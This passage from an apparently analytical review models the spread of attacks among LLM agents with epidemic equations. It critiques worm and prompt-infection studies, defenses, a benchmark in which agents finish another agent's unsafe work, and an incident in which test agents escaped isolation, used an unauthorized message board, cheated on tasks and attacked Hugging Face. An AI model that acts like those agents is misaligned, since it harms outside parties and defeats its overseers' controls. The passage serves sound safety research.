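For example, if β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, R is 4 and infections grow by 30% per round at first. Ma and colleagues state that the infected share keeps rising whenever the condition holds, but in their equation it levels off at 1 − 2γ/β, or 75% in this example. If γ rises to 0.5, R falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out.

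*Agent Smith* therefore supports the part of the calculation in which repeated random contacts turn a probability of infection per exposure into an epidemic. It is a poor test of the effect of diversity because, as Ma and colleagues point out, the attack exploits a visual encoder (the part of a model that turns an image into numbers) that the agents share. Schaeffer and colleagues found that optimized images rarely work on other models unless the models are nearly identical, so a population with several unrelated encoders might have stopped this payload.

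### What later defenses did to the spread

Earlier defenses against such images released a harmless competing image, called a cure factor, that agents pick even more readily than the attacker's. The cure spreads from agent to agent just as the attack does. According to Ma and colleagues, the cure displaces the attack if infected agents adopt it more easily than clean agents adopt the attack, and more easily than cured agents become infected again. They object that the agents then all keep picking the cure image, so their conversations become nearly identical.

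Ma and colleagues instead have each agent check itself for signs of infection. Before talking to others, the agent simulates several future conversations, taking on a different personality in each. A clean agent's images and answers vary, while an infected agent keeps returning to the same image and the same harmful content, whatever its personality. If the variety of its images and the variety of its answers both fall below levels measured in clean populations, the agent treats itself as infected.

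The cleaning method depends on how long ago the infection happened. If the agent's simulated behavior has changed sharply since the last check, the infection is probably recent, and the agent restores an earlier version of its album. If the behavior is harmful but stable, the agent divides the album into smaller and smaller parts, testing each one, until it finds and deletes the attacker's image. In the experiments, this cut the highest cumulative infection rate from over 95% to below 5.47%.

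The method works mainly by raising γ in the equation. Since agents make half a contact per round and β can't exceed 1, R stays below 1 for any payload if agents clean more than half of all infections in each round. The OpenClaw projection required a higher cleaning rate, 67% to 81%, because its agents made five contacts per cycle.

Cleaned agents can be infected again, and the method relies on infected agents repeating themselves. An attacker could design an image that agents pick less often, which might escape detection but would also spread more slowly. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment with instructions that spread over several steps, in which defenses of this general kind reduced the spread but could also make agents worse at working together.

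### The same attack on two models

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* tested the same payload under the same conditions on two models from different companies, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both followed the payload's instructions 100% of the time in single-step and multi-step tests.

The paper doesn't state how many trials the 100% result represents. Three successes in three trials would be compatible with a true rate as low as 37%, while 100 successes in 100 trials would put it above 97%. The paper concludes that the weakness lies mainly in how agents are built, and leaves a fuller comparison of models for later. Two models are too few to support that conclusion, especially since success rates ranged from 40% to 84% across the five models in *AgentWorm*.

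The result shows that one payload can sometimes work on two model families. It would be better evidence about an outbreak if the paper reported chains in which agents on the two models alternated, and how many attempts each step took.

### Inheriting another agent's unsafe work

Wu and colleagues call their set of 20 test scenarios RogueHandoff-20. Each scenario is an office or technical task, such as handling a refund or managing medical data, in which one action would break a rule. The agent received each task in three forms: as a normal task, with a direct request to break the rule, and as unfinished work from another agent that was about to break it.

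| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

Each percentage is the share of scenarios in which the agent carried out the harmful action. Software checked this against a protected record of the agent's actions, so the results don't depend on a judge's reading of an answer.

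Jailbreak rates can give a misleading estimate of the susceptible fraction, as the last two columns show. GLM-5.3 carried out 20% of direct harmful requests, but 55% of the same actions when they looked like work already under way. If each infected agent exposed three others, R would be 0.6 at the lower rate, so an outbreak would die out, and 1.65 at the higher rate, so it would grow.

Neither value is a real reproduction number, because the experiment ended when the agent acted. The researchers also placed the unsafe history in the agent's own record of the task, where it probably has more authority than a message from a stranger would. But an agent can also spread a plan without carrying it out, and the experiment would miss this.

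The highest rate, 95%, was for a Qwen model, and a modified Qwen model had also written the unsafe histories. But the tested model also obeyed 90% of direct requests, so this result is only weak evidence that models are more susceptible to histories written by a model from their own family. With only 20 scenarios per model and one run of each, a measured rate of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 64%. The low rates for normal tasks are uncertain too. If agents broke a rule on their own in 1% of tasks, a sample of 20 would contain no violations 82% of the time.

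Wu and colleagues also shortened the inherited histories for two of the models. DeepSeek carried out no harmful actions when it received about a quarter, half or three-quarters of a history, but the rate was 85% with the full history, which ends with a harmful command ready to run. In all 60 shortened runs, DeepSeek ran out of time or left the task unfinished rather than choosing the safe option. GLM-5.3-Flash carried out six harmful actions in its 60 shortened runs, all when the history ended with a complete command.

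This suggests that a payload's infectiousness may depend on a small part of it, the command. If an agent summarizes its work before handing it over and leaves out the command, the next agent may be much less likely to act, even if the summary keeps the goal. The evidence is preliminary because the researchers didn't vary the presence of a command separately from the length of the history.

### False claims in single-model and mixed groups

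*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) comes closest to comparing a monoculture with a mix of models. A hallucination is a false or unsupported claim that a model presents as fact. Six agents answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds and read one another's answers between rounds. The table compares groups in which all the agents use the same model with a group in which two agents use each of three models. The defense checks claims against outside information, gives less weight to unreliable agents and excludes the worst ones.

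| Group | False claims | R, no defense | R, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six GPT-5.3 agents | 14.8% | 1.22 | 0.91 |
| Six Qwen3.8-Max agents | 10.4% | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Six DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents | 8.8% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two agents on each model | 11.8% | 1.08 | 0.81 |

The mixed group's R of 1.08 is close to the average of the three single-model groups, 1.05, so mixing offered no extra protection. The group with only DeepSeek agents did better than the mixed group, as the Kimi agents did in *AgentWorm*.

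In a mixed group of six where everyone reads everyone else, each agent has five contacts, only one of which runs the same model. If false claims had spread only between agents on the same model, the group's R would have been far lower, at about a fifth of 1.05, or 0.21. Taken at face value, the table implies that false claims pass between model families about as easily as within them.

This result should be read with caution. Jamshidi calculates R by adding up estimated probabilities that one agent adopts another's claim, not by counting adoptions. These estimates depend on how confident the source is, how much the two agents disagree and how they are connected. The formula has no direct term for whether two agents run the same model, so a difference between families can affect R only indirectly. The sum also includes contacts that already believe the claim and so can't be newly infected.

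Some of the published values are also hard to reconcile. R for an undefended group under no attack is 0.34 in two tables but 0.04 in a third. One comparison gives a single agent an R of 0.34, although it has no other agent to infect. R rises only from 0.89 to 1.31 as the group grows from three agents to 12. If all the agents read one another, each agent's contacts would rise from two to 11, and R should rise much more unless each contact became far less influential.

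The spread of false claims is also harder to measure than the spread of payloads, because two agents can make the same mistake without either influencing the other. Kohli's results show that errors are strongly correlated even between models from different families. To separate spread from coincidence, researchers would need to give some agents the same questions without letting them see any other agent's answers. The difference between these agents and those that could see other agents' answers would then measure spread.

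### The Hugging Face incident

The same problem arises in the largest real case. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of the agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but many found a way to communicate.

Wu and colleagues examined 14 public setups for testing agents and found one in which two supposedly isolated agents could exchange text under the default network settings. Disabling the receiving agent's network access blocked the exchange. So an operator may wrongly believe that k is zero. The test showed only that the agents could communicate, not that they would find or use the connection on their own.

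METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated what happened at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

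The susceptible fraction depends on which agents count as exposed. Of the 1,200 agents that used the board, 700, or 58%, took part in the attack. But the 1,200 include agents that used the board at times other than the afternoon of July 11 and may never have encountered the plan. The vast majority of the agents using it that afternoon took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few percent of the total.

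The agents on the board were also not a random sample. Many had received impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat. An agent that finds a message while looking for ways to cheat would probably join an attack more readily than one that receives the same message during an ordinary task. METR's detailed analysis covers only agents that used the board, so it can't show how the others would have responded.

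Some agents may also have reached the same strategy independently. They had similar tasks, and another message board had appeared about five hours before the main one. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already used the same internal software repository to communicate in May. Wu and colleagues list shared task inputs, independent discovery and an undetected channel as possible reasons so many agents ended up on one board.

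There is still evidence that agents influenced one another. One agent coordinated much of the work by assigning tasks, which others then divided and passed on. METR checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments traceable to this coordinator. Instructions therefore spread through the group, but an agent that received an assignment was only exposed and may not have been infected.

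The number of active agents can't be used to estimate R either. It rose partly because OpenAI launched new batches on July 10 and 11, and it fell partly because many runs ended early on July 12. Fitting an epidemic curve to it would count the launches as infections and the ended runs as recoveries. METR also warns that its data miss a small part of the communication and that it relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts.

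The incident doesn't show whether attacks transfer between different companies' models. OpenAI says the evaluations involved several of its own models and that the main driver was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. There was also no single payload to measure, since the agents developed and revised their plans as they talked.

A controlled experiment would give all the agents the same tasks but give only a random half access to a message board. If 30% of the agents with access and 10% of those without it attempted the same prohibited action, the board would account for the difference of 20 percentage points. Researchers could also record which messages each agent read before it acted, and use these records to estimate how many others each agent influenced.

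### Which parts of the calculation the cases test

| Case | What researchers measured | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Morris II | Infection and onward spread | Three, tested separately |
| *Prompt Infection* | Infection and onward spread | Two from one company |
| *Agent Smith* | Onward spread through a large simulated population, with an equation that includes recovery | One in the million-agent simulation |
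| *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* | Infection over one or more steps | Two from different companies |
| Wu and colleagues | Possible exposure, and the first two stages of infection in a separate experiment | Several families receiving histories from one |
| Jamshidi | Estimated probability of adopting false claims | Three families, alone and mixed |
| Hugging Face incident | Use of a shared board and participation in an attack, without controlled exposure | Several from one company |

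None of these cases is an outbreak measured across model families with known transfer rates. The single-model simulations support using epidemic equations for agents, and the results on different models show that a payload or an unsafe plan can work on more than one family. Evidence is still missing on the transfer matrix's entries between families, and on whether those entries predict what happens when agents from those families interact.

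Jamshidi's mixed group can't fill this gap, because its R comes from a formula rather than counted infections. *AgentWorm* counted infections, but it calculated the results for its mixed population from separate results for each model.

An experiment could show which calculation to trust when two methods disagree. In the example with families A and B, averaging all the transfer rates puts a rewritten payload above the threshold, while the next-generation matrix puts it below. Researchers could measure two real families with transfer rates similar to those in the example, then release a harmless payload into a mixed population. The outbreak should grow if averaging is correct and eventually shrink if the matrix is correct. Researchers would have to follow it for more than a few steps, because an outbreak below the threshold can still grow at first.
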